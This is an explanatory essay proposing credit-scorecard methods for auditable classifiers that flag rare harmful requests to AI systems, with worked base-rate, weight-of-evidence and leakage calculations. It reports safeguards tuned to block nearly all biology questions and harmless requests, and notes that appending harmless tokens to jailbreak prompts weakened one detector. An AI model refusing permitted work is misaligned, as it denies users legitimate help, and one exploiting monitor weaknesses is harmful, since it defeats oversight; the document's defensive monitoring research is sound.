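# Credit-style scorecards as auditable classifiers for rare harmful requests to AI systems

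## What a credit scorecard is and what a misuse classifier has to do

A credit scorecard is a table that turns facts about a loan applicant into a score. Each row lists a value or range for one fact, such as one late payment in the past two years, and assigns it a fixed number of points. The lender finds the rows that fit the applicant, adds up the points and compares the total with a cutoff. American lenders have used scorecards since the late 1950s.

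A misuse classifier is a model that monitors the traffic of a deployed AI system and flags requests or conversations that seek harmful help, for instance with malware or a biological weapon. AI companies commonly build these classifiers from neural networks, which may have billions of weights with no individual meaning that an outsider could inspect. The main appeal of using a scorecard instead is that it has only a few dozen weights, which fit on a page. It is less clear whether scorecards would keep this advantage when applied to conversations rather than loan files.

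### Scoring one applicant

The card below is invented. It uses three facts, called predictors, and divides each into ranges, called bins. The model treats all values in a bin as the same. More points mean more risk.

| Predictor | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | below 50% | 0 |
| | 50% to 90% | 15 |
| | above 90% | 30 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none | 0 |
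| | one | 20 |
| | two or more | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | ten years or more | 0 |
| | three to ten years | 5 |
| | under three years | 15 |

Take an applicant who uses 60% of the available credit, has paid late once and opened the oldest account five years ago. The total is 15 + 20 + 5 = 40. If the lender turns down anyone with 50 points or more, this applicant gets the loan. A second late payment would have raised the total to 60 and lost it, and the clerk could point to the row responsible. (Lenders usually run the scale the other way, so that a high score marks a safe borrower. For a detector of harm it is less confusing if the score rises with the danger.)

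The points represent the odds of default, which are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Suppose a total of zero corresponds to odds of 1 to 80, and every 20 points double the odds. Then 40 points mean odds of 1 to 20, a default probability just under 5%, and 60 points mean 1 to 10, or about 9%. Because the card adds points but each addition multiplies the odds, the underlying model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The applicant with 40 points has log-odds of −3.0, and the second late payment raises that to −2.3.

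Logistic regression is the usual method for finding the weights. It assumes that the log-odds equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors, and it picks the weights that make the outcomes in past data most probable. For the invented card, the equation is log-odds = −4.38 + 0.0347 × points. Builders of real cards normally replace each bin with its weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly the bin indicates default, then fit the regression and scale the result to points.

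A commercial card is not much bigger than this one. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives eight to fifteen as the typical number of predictors. Predictors of credit risk overlap heavily, so one that looks strong alone may add little once the others are in the model. The report also gives a rule of thumb that the data should contain at least 1,500 defaults, though some builders use fewer. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* works through a complete calculation, fitting a card with two predictors to 4,000 simulated borrowers. More points mean a safer borrower. A self-employed applicant with debts at 32% of income earns 271.0 points for the debt ratio and 260.9 for the employment, and the total of 531.9 corresponds to a default probability of 17.5%.

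### Why lenders kept the card

Lenders used points to score applicants before they had statistics to support the scores. In the early systems that Kiviat (2019) describes, professionals got more points than labourers and home owners more than renters, partly because the designers thought occupation and home ownership showed moral character. David Durand, a doctoral student, usually gets the credit for the first statistical treatment, a 1941 study of instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. Its influence on practice is uncertain, according to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007). Two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac, founded a company in 1956 and wrote to fifty large lenders. Only American Investment of St. Louis replied, and by 1958 they had installed the first commercial scorecards there. The scorecards were printed on cards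 and needed only addition because retail clerks without calculators had to use them. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers scored their applicants.

Scorecards appealed to lenders partly for economic reasons. The Federal Reserve explains that a scorecard is expensive to develop but costs little more to run on a few million cases than on a few hundred. It also treats identical files the same way, while two loan officers may not. And it lets an applicant's strength in one area offset a weakness in another, whereas older rules often rejected applicants as soon as they failed one requirement.

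Those reasons explain why lenders score by formula, but not why they kept such a simple formula after machine learning offered more flexible ones. Part of the reason, according to Szepannek (2020) in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, is that regulators want models that people can understand, and newer methods do not always predict better on credit data. At FICO, the company that Fair and Isaac founded, analysts first fit an unrestricted algorithm to find patterns, then convert the result into a scorecard for actual use, because legal and operational constraints may rule out using the algorithm directly. FICO says that the conversion loses very little, though this is the judgement of a company that sells scorecards.

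### What happens to a flagged request

A misuse classifier has a harder job than a loan clerk in at least one respect, because it has to check all use of the system, while the clerk assesses only people who apply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are themselves Claude models, prompted or specially fine-tuned, and several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for one kind of harm. They must process trillions of tokens (word fragments) without using much computing power or getting in the way of harmless users.

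Developers respond to flags in different ways. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply, or warn the user and in severe cases close the account. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. OpenAI (2025) combines real-time classifiers with human review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and offline detection afterwards. OpenAI warns that these safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

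How much a mistake matters depends on what the classifier's decision triggers. A wrong refusal ends somebody's work, whereas a wrong referral to a second classifier uses a little computing time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits this difference with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It is therefore acceptable for the first classifier to make wrong referrals fairly often.

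Companies also choose how many mistakes to accept. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic said it had tuned them to be cautious and that they would catch harmless requests. It had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new biology classifier cut those interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. The launch figure therefore largely reflected Anthropic's policy and is very weak evidence of how many users meant harm.

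### Ten million conversations

Companies rarely publish how many requests are meant to cause harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method for estimating how common violations are, but the actual rates are confidential, and the method's daily estimates become very uncertain when violations are rare. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy even without other safeguards, which leaves about 1 in 2,100 that would not. That figure covers the model's outputs in one category, and the rate of harmful requests could be quite different.

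The example that follows is therefore invented. An AI system handles 10,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 are benign.

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, here 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. In log-odds that is −9.2, far below the loan applicant's −3.0. Lenders rarely face a base rate this low. In the German credit data that many students of credit scoring practise on, 300 of 1,000 borrowers default.

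Suppose a classifier flags 800 of the harmful conversations and 99,990 of the benign ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of benign cases that it flags, is 1%. But its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is only 0.8% (800 out of 100,790). If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, finding those 800 conversations would take about 8,400 hours.

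The formula behind this appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, where the same trouble arises:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is tiny too. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.008%, or 8 in every 100,000 benign conversations.

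Measured precision also collapses on a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.879, which means it ranks a random attacked case above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time. When its threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% if 2% of cases are attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% are. The invented base rate is lower still, at 0.01%.

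Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. At the 2% rate, that detector's precision is 11.7% if all the harmless cases are ordinary ones and 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. A misuse classifier that performs well on chat about recipes may do much worse on questions from working virologists.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives conversations a 2% probability of harm, about 2 in 100 of them turn out harmful. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every conversation in the example a 0.01% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated on average but would detect nothing.

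The operator needs labelled examples to build any such model. In the invented case, the labelled sample holds all 1,000 harmful conversations and 100,000 benign ones drawn at random. No real operator could be sure of having found every harmful conversation, and even this sample falls short of the lenders' rule of thumb of 1,500 bad cases. Harmful conversations also make up about 1 in 100 of the sample, against 1 in 10,000 of the traffic. The classifier above would flag 800 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations in the sample, a precision of 44%. But each benign conversation in the sample represents about a hundred in the traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be right in use. An operator who didn't adjust for this would expect nearly half of them to be right.

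### The proposal, and what anyone has tried

If someone built the scorecard anyway, its rows might assign a set number of points each to a request for step-by-step instructions, a named pathogen, and an account with earlier violations. An auditor could recompute any flagged conversation's score by hand, see which rows pushed it over the cutoff, and dispute a particular number. If the operator changed a row, anyone could work out in advance which conversations the change would affect. With a neural classifier, the auditor mostly has to run test cases and observe the outputs, and retraining may change its behaviour on cases nobody thought to test. A person can read every weight in a scorecard, which might make it easier to check and help an auditor discover sooner if it works badly, but it would not necessarily be more accurate.

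A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no published trial of a complete scorecard, with named predictors, bins and points, on AI misuse traffic. The search was narrow, so a published trial may well exist, and a company could have run one without publishing it. For now, the case for scorecards has to rest on evidence about their parts.

Two of those parts already exist in separate systems. *PL-Guard* (2026) starts from named statements about a request, for example that it asks for practical steps towards real-world wrongdoing, or for a legal or ethical analysis of a sensitive topic. An auditor could read these much as a lender reads the rows of a scorecard, but the system combines them by probabilistic logic, without bins or points. The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues ran on production traffic computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability exactly as logistic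 regression does, so the arithmetic of a scorecard has already been tested at scale. However, its inputs are activations, which are unnamed numbers inside the language model it monitors.

Turning records into named attributes is the difficult part, as it was in credit. Fair and Isaac's early data was on loan offices' handwritten ledger cards, and the company paid housewives by the piece to turn them into codes. One of them told Poon, "You couldn't just copy it. That was the hard part, coding it." But somebody can look up a late payment, whereas deciding if a question about a virus amounts to a request for practical instructions means judging the text. For ten million conversations, a language model would probably have to make that judgement.

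## Turning a conversation into named predictors

The feature extractor turns a conversation, and whatever the operator knows about the account, into predictors. It can be as simple as a word counter or as complicated as a large language model.

A user might ask for a program that records everything typed on a partner's laptop and evades antivirus software. A scorecard could have rows for malware, working code and hiding from the victim, but a person or an automated system must first decide which rows apply.

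### Counting words and formats

The extractor that takes the least compute counts things such as words from a list, blocks of code or pieces of encoded text, or measures the length of the message. Anyone with the text and the list can repeat the count and get the same answer.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) examines the keywords that separate jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from genuine prompts. It suggests that a prompt which refers to itself may be a warning sign. But the best results came from fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, on the whole text, which leaves no named predictors for a scorecard.

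Counts can't distinguish the jealous partner from a security lecturer who asks how keystroke recorders escape antivirus software, because both use the same words. They also miss a partner who avoids those words and asks for "a little helper that saves what she types". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found that counts performed worse than a fine-tuned neural network in a different task, telling AI-written text from human writing. A classifier built on more than 930 features of punctuation, grammar and function words had an AUROC of 0.777 on an unfamiliar test set, against 0.856 for the network.

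### Asking a language model

An operator could instead give a language model the conversation, a written question and a fixed scale, and take the answer as the predictor. For operational specificity, the scale might look like this (also invented):

| Rating | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | no practical information, for example history or opinion |
| 1 | a general explanation of how something works |
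| 2 | the names of methods, tools or materials |
| 3 | steps for part of the task |
| 4 | something ready to use, such as full instructions or working code |

The partner's request gets a 4 and the lecturer's question a 1. Anyone who can see the conversation and the table can also rate it and dispute the model's rating. The five levels could also serve as bins without further work. *BingoGuard* (Yin et al., 2025) describes similar written scales for 11 harmful topics, although they are used to grade the severity of a model's responses rather than users' requests.

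The system that comes closest to a scorecard for AI prompts is the one that Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) present in *SafetyAnalyst*. Two fine-tuned copies of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, start from the assumption that an assistant complies with the prompt. One lists the harms that could follow and the other the benefits, with the people affected, the action, the effect, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect is. Each effect then contributes the product of its weights to a total:

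harmfulness = sum over effects of (discount × action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × immediacy weight)

The formula has 28 weights, which Li and colleagues fitted to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Beneficial effects count as negative, but only 7.59% as much as harmful ones. Surprisingly, defamation has the largest weight of all the harmful actions, ahead of child harm. Anyone can read the weights, and an auditor would want to ask about both of these results.

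The inputs are harder to read because there are so many of them. A prompt typically yields more than ten affected parties, three to ten actions for each and three to seven effects for each action, so a single score rests on at least 90 effects and possibly several hundred. Li and colleagues asked 126 online workers whether the generated features were plausible, and the workers broadly agreed, with some variation. But agreeing with a plausible suggestion is easier than arriving at the same rating independently.

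The system's average F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 81.2 across six public benchmark sets. WildGuard, a conventional neural moderation model, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6 when simply asked to classify the prompts. WildGuard did better than the system on four of the six sets, but its average was pulled down by a poor result on one set that contains more than half of the prompts. The system's longer analysis is also slow, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt against WildGuard's 0.22 on the same hardware. At that speed, ten million prompts would take 17,000 GPU-hours, so an operator would probably want to run it only on conversations that a faster method had already flagged.

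### Letting the model write the questions

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), a language model also chooses which questions to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no questions and answers them for every training example, and a logistic regression learns to classify from the answers. Claude then receives a report on which examples the regression got wrong, how often each question gets a yes in each class, and how much accuracy drops without it. It keeps the useful questions and replaces the others, and the process repeats for 15 rounds.

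Butler and colleagues compared the evolved questions with the model's first attempt and with the model's own verdict when it classified each example directly:

| Task | First attempt | Evolved questions | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions) | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| HELOC (credit risk, two classes) | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
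| Average | 60.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

Evolution added 2.9 points on average, though it made results on AG News slightly worse. The experiments were small, with 500 examples per task. On HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit lines, the gain was 3.7 points, which is smaller than the 5.7-point standard deviation of the first-attempt results across test splits.

The direct verdict on HELOC was hardly better than a coin toss. The test set was balanced, but the model put 81% of applicants in the risky class. The evolved questions did much better, and their top row asks whether an applicant's revolving debt is above 40 on the report's scale. A credit officer can check that against the file. (Some other rows would need explaining first. Two of them refer to "illegal" trades, which probably means delinquent accounts.)

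This result doesn't justify expecting the same from misuse detection, because the HELOC extractor mostly compares a number in the file with a threshold, while rating operational specificity takes judgement. Butler and colleagues told their model to avoid questions that need subjective judgement. They also warn that a miscalibrated extractor can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend validating the extracted values separately from the final classifier's accuracy.

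Language models may be poorly calibrated on harm in particular. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) compared language models' rankings of harmful outputs with those of students and, for 85 prompts, experts. The models' rankings were more like each other than like the students', and the humans found more of the outputs harmful. Current models may well do better than the older ones tested, but the result is a reason not to validate one language model's ratings only against another's.

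### Features inside the model

An extractor can also use a language model's internal activations as it processes the conversation. Activations are the numbers each layer uses to represent a token, often thousands per token. A single activation tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to name as a predictor. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that converts this list of numbers into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each entry in the new list, called a feature, responds to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of antivirus software.

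If x is the original list, h the longer one and x̂ an attempt to rebuild x from h, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error of the rebuilt list. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The formula doesn't name the features, so another language model usually names each one afterwards, using passages in which that feature is strongly active.

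Dugan and colleagues test each name before they use the feature. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite writes a description of at most 20 words from 10 documents, then predicts from the description alone how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 documents. In their stricter version, they discard any feature whose predicted and actual responses have a rank correlation below 0.7, and fit a sparse logistic regression to the rest. One such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the test set where the neural network reached 0.856. On text like its training data, it was slightly worse than the network, at 0.969 against 0.998.

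The names also helped with auditing. All the trained detectors were almost perfect at spotting AI-written peer reviews, which looked suspicious. One of the strongest features was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Anyone reading the feature list can see this and decide whether the detector should use such a quirk.

Even a name that passes the test can be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the data, the description will leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score. When they informally checked a set of features, about half had descriptions that were too broad to some degree.

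Detecting misuse is a different task from detecting AI-written text, and the feature names have looked worse on harmful prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists the features that are most active on these prompts. The top one concerns legal limits on free speech, which is related to harmful requests, but others are described as being about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. An operator could not defend a decision by citing a scorecard row called "health-conscious drinks". In the autoencoder that *ConceptGuard* (2025) trained on harmful prompts, most of the features examined were hardly ever active, and some responded to boilerplate.

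Researchers fit readable models to such features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a sparse logistic model on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign ones. In the earlier example of ten million conversations, a 5% false-flag rate would produce about 500,000 false flags.

A shorter list would at least be easier to check, since a person can go through a few dozen names but not thousands. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select only the features that a task needs, typically a few dozen, by repeatedly adding the one that best explains where the small model still differs from an opaque one. They caution that a feature with a good name may still track a spurious correlation, and the weights on such features may not hold up on new data.

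### Seven numbers from the layers

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compress activations much further. Their detector, HERALD, follows a prompt through every layer of a language model and summarises the path in seven numbers.

Each layer first needs a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt find it with linear discriminant analysis, which takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups and corrects for the variation within each group:

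direction ∝ S⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_safe)

Here μ is a group's average and S measures the variation within groups. For a new prompt, HERALD computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at the prompt's last token. The cosine tends to climb from layer to layer for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for benign ones.

The seven numbers that describe that curve are its final value, its average, its total rise, how sharply it bends, the share of steps that go up, the first layer at which it crosses a threshold, and its value at that layer. A network with 288 parameters uses them to make the classification.

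With the open model OLMo2-7B underneath, HERALD had an average F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 87.8 for the best of four standalone guard models. With the three other underlying models tested, HERALD scored between 84.7 and 86.3, below the best guard. Even with OLMo2, it trailed that guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and by 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation data, where Mohammad and Bayazıt suspect that much of the harm is implicit or depends on context.

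The side result that matters more for a scorecard is that plain logistic regression on the same seven numbers came within about one point of the small network. Someone could therefore bin the numbers and print them as a card, but the card would be hard to interpret. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, the directions alone contain about 131,000 fitted numbers. An auditor with access to the model could recompute the layer at which the curve crosses the threshold, but could not tell from the request for a keystroke recorder whether layer 7 was correct.

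### The account's history

Account records resemble a lender's data more closely than anything in the text does. A system can look up the number of flags in the past 90 days or the age of the account, and an auditor with access to the logs could repeat the lookup. Account history can also contain relevant information that a single message lacks. For example, the user who wants the keystroke recorder may have asked last week how to read somebody else's messages.

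Unlike a late payment, an earlier flag is only a classifier's output unless a person has confirmed it. If the classifier keeps mistaking a virologist's questions for misuse, each mistake raises the score of the next question, and the card counts the same error repeatedly. New accounts have no history, and a banned user may be able to open one. A search found no published measurement of how much account history improves misuse detection.

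### When a predictor carries more than its name

A scorecard that adds up a language model's ratings is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. Most research on these models uses images, and it has found a problem called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not suggest.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This may help the model get the right answer, so its accuracy gives no warning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition formally. A concept leaks information about the task when

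I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Y is the final label, C the true value of the concept, Ĉ the value that the model assigns, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In terms of the card, a rating for operational specificity leaks if it predicts harm better than real operational specificity does.

Leakage can be so strong that the concepts' names hardly matter. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) classified images into ten kinds of object using 60 concepts. Two standard methods were right about 91% of the time with concepts chosen for the task, and accuracy was still 89.2% with random phrases from a dictionary. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers from an image model, and 60 such sums preserve most of the useful information whatever the phrases mean. One model's explanation for a picture of a cat included the concept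 "vehicle body paint".

Binning the ratings should reduce leakage somewhat. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in an older method whose final step reads class information from continuous concept scores. A five-level rating can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which leaves far less room for hidden information. But the answer to "is this harmful?" is only one bit, so a single rating could still leak it.

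A language model that takes a request to be malicious might give it a 4 for specificity even if the request is vague. If the same happened on every row, the card's ten scores would all repeat one opaque classifier's verdict under different names. The points would still add up correctly, and that last step would still be readable. But an auditor who reads "operational specificity: 4, 30 points" learns something about the request only if the extractor measures operational specificity.

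*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) shows that language models blur features together. The researchers generated 200 cover letters with 16 relevant characteristics planted in them, then asked GPT-5.4 to find the features that distinguish the letters and a smaller model to score them. Of the 21 features GPT-5.4 proposed, only 13 tracked a single planted characteristic, and three of the 16 characteristics were missed. When several models each examined part of the letters and pooled their findings, they tracked 12 characteristics, one of them under the wrong name. The paper's proposed method, which asks a model to compare letters in pairs and fits a statistical model to the answers, recovered all 16.

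### Testing an extractor

An operator could test each predictor before giving it any points. The obvious start is agreement with people. Two raters apply the written scale to the same conversations, without seeing the model's ratings or the final verdict. A common measure for ordered ratings is the weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

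The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model should agree with the two human raters about as well as they agree with each other. If the raters can't agree with each other, the question needs rewriting or should be left off the scorecard.

Raters need a sample of conversations from every level of the extractor's ratings, because a random sample of traffic would contain few of its mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of the ten million conversations deserve a 4 for specificity, and that the extractor gives a 4 to 90% of them and, wrongly, to 0.5% of the rest. It is then right about whether a conversation deserves a 4 more than 99% of the time. Yet it gives a 4 to 58,950 conversations, and only 9,000 of them, about 15%, deserve it.

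Rewriting the conversations also tests the ratings. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should leave the rating in the same bin. An edit that removes only one property should lower that property's rating without moving the others. Dugan and colleagues tried something similar. They asked a model to remove one feature at a time from a text, then compared the change in the detector's output with the importance the detector had assigned to that feature. The rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied text. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested stability by adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts. HERALD's F1 with one of the models fell from 86.3 to 81.5, although the request had not changed.

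To test for leakage, the operator can take conversations that people rated the same and check whether the model's rating still predicts harm among them. If it does, the model may be measuring specificity more finely than the raters, or its overall verdict may be affecting its rating. A decoy question, such as whether the request mentions the weather, could help decide which. People's answers to it should barely predict harm. If the model's answers predict harm noticeably better than people's do, its verdict is probably affecting its other ratings too.

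None of these tests replaces the others. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck for toxic comments and points out that an automatically generated name can sound plausible when the evidence for it is weak. The paper checks separately whether the evidence supports the name and whether the classifier relies on the concept. A scorecard makes the second check easy because the points are printed on it, but the first requires human raters. Ten predictors with five levels each, 50 conversations per level and two raters would require 5,000 ratings, or about 83 hours at a minute each. The operator would have to repeat this work whenever it replaced the language model that supplies the scorecard's ratings, even if no number on the card had changed.

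## Binning and weight of evidence when harmful examples are few

An extractor can rate every conversation from 0 to 4 for operational specificity. To decide how many points each rating adds to the score, scorecard builders count how often it occurs among the harmful and benign cases in a labelled sample. They give the most points to ratings that are far more common among the harmful cases. Anyone with the sample can repeat the count, but it is reliable only if there are enough harmful cases.

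### From counts to points

The invented sample has 1,000 harmful conversations and 100,000 benign ones. Suppose the extractor rates them as follows, and the builder combines ratings 0 and 1 into one bin because few harmful conversations get either rating.

| Rating | Benign cases | Harmful cases | Share of benign | Share of harmful | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 90,000 | 100 | 90% | 10% | −2.20 | −63 |
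| 2 | 8,000 | 200 | 8% | 20% | 0.92 | 26 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 300 | 1.8% | 30% | 2.81 | 81 |
| 4 | 200 | 400 | 0.2% | 40% | 5.30 | 153 |

The weight of evidence (WoE) compares the two shares:

WoE = ln(bin's share of harmful cases / bin's share of benign cases)

A rating of 4 is 200 times as common among harmful conversations as among benign ones, so its weight of evidence (WoE) is ln 200, or 5.30. A WoE of zero means the rating is equally common in both groups. *A comparative analysis of the UK and Italian small businesses* (2014) also gives riskier groups positive values, but many credit texts invert the ratio, which reverses the sign.

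If 20 points double the odds of harm, one unit of log-odds equals 20 / ln 2, or 28.85 points. Multiplying each WoE by 28.85 gives the last column. To avoid negative points, an operator can add 63 to every row and raise the cutoff by 63.

These points are right only if specificity is the sole predictor. People who want something ready to use often ask for working code too, so a scorecard that gave full points for both would count much of the same evidence twice. Logistic regression corrects for this by fitting a multiplier for each predictor. If the multiplier for specificity were 0.6, a rating of 4 would add 92 points instead of 153.

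*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) defines what a predictor adds once the others are known. In its example, applicants who are alike in every other respect have a 10% chance of default, and information about their revolving credit raises that to 20%. This multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, so the information adds ln 2.25, or 0.81, to the log odds, which is 23 points on the scale used here.

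The regression could instead fit a separate weight for every bin. As *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* points out, 20 predictors with eight bins each would then need 160 weights rather than 20, and with little data many of them would mostly fit noise. According to Szepannek, WoE tends to be better on small datasets, while separate weights may predict better when there is plenty of data. The choice may not matter much. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) compared both methods and a constrained tree model on credit data, and all three had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84.

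### Why an enriched sample will do

Harmful conversations are a hundred times as common in this sample as in the traffic, yet the WoE is the same in both. Sudjianto and Burakov show why by writing it as a difference:

WoE = log-odds in the bin − log-odds in the whole sample

In the sample, the bin for a rating of 4 has 400 harmful cases and 200 benign ones, so its log-odds are 0.69. The log-odds for the whole sample are −4.61, a difference of 5.30. In the full traffic of ten million conversations, the same 400 harmful cases sit among 19,998 benign ones. The bin's log-odds fall to −3.91, but those for the whole traffic are −9.21, so the difference is still 5.30.

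An operator can therefore choose bins and compute WoE on an enriched sample, then correct only the regression's constant. This works if the benign cases are a random sample of benign traffic and the harmful ones are typical of harmful traffic. It fails if, for instance, all the harmful cases came from an old classifier that recognised only blatant requests.

The probability that a conversation rated 4 is harmful does change, from two thirds in the sample to only 2% in the traffic. A scorecard has to add 9.2 units of log-odds, or 266 points, to bring a conversation from the base rate to even odds. A rating of 4 adds a little over half of that.

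### Is an information value of 4.8 suspicious?

The information value (IV) combines the bins into one measure of how well a predictor separates harmful from benign cases:

IV = sum over bins of (share of harmful − share of benign) × WoE

The four bins contribute 1.76, 0.11, 0.79 and 2.11 to the information value (IV), for a total of about 4.8. By the usual rule of thumb in credit, an IV below 0.02 is useless, 0.1 to 0.3 is medium, 0.3 to 0.5 is strong, and anything above 0.5 is suspicious. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* advises checking such a predictor for leakage.

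Rojas, Alvarez and Rojas (2023), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Information Value (IV)*, looked for the origin of these IV thresholds and found no mathematical argument for them. Scorecard builders don't always follow them. In *Credit Scoring Walk-through*, a worked example on home-equity loans, the debt-to-income ratio has an IV of 2.19, and the author keeps it as an extremely strong predictor.

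Even so, 4.8 is high enough to need an explanation. The specificity rating alone would have an AUROC of 0.93, whereas *Credit Scoring Walk-through* gives 0.70 to 0.85 for complete application scorecards with 10 to 15 predictors.

Leakage is a real possibility if the same language model supplied both the ratings and the labels, because the IV would then mostly measure how consistent the model's labels are with its ratings. To check for this, the operator could have people label a few hundred conversations from each bin without seeing the ratings, then recompute the WoE. If the WoE for a rating of 4 fell from 5.3 to 2, leakage would be the likely reason.

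The sample may also just be easy, since most of its benign conversations look nothing like a request for malware. Suppose the operator replaced the random benign conversations with ones from virologists, security lecturers and crime novelists, and 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of them fell into the four bins. The IV would drop from 4.8 to 0.25, even though the extractor and the harmful conversations hadn't changed. An IV of 4.8 is the right figure for a card that screens all traffic, but 0.25 is closer to what the card could achieve as the second stage of a cascade.

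A predictor can also be genuine and have a very high IV without being good enough. Flagging every conversation rated 4 would catch 40% of the harmful ones, but 98% of the flags would be wrong. Lenders can be wary of an IV above 0.5 because they rarely need one that high. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a scorecard made only of predictors with IVs that lenders consider normal would probably not be much use.

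### Choosing the bins

The specificity scale already has five values, but account age in days may have thousands, so someone has to decide where to divide it into bins.

The builder begins with fine cuts, for example 20 groups with equal numbers of conversations. Another way is to grow a small decision tree, which tries many possible cuts, keeps the one that best separates harmful from benign cases, and then cuts the resulting groups in the same way. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) gives the usual criterion, the fall in entropy:

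gain = H(all cases) − sum over groups of (group's share of cases) × H(group)

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the harmful share. H is zero when all the cases are of one kind and largest when they are evenly mixed.

The builder then merges neighbouring groups that have similar harm rates. If accounts less than 10 days old and accounts 10 to 20 days old send harmful requests at about the same rate, they can share a bin. The ChiMerge method automates this by repeatedly joining the neighbouring groups whose counts differ least on a chi-squared test.

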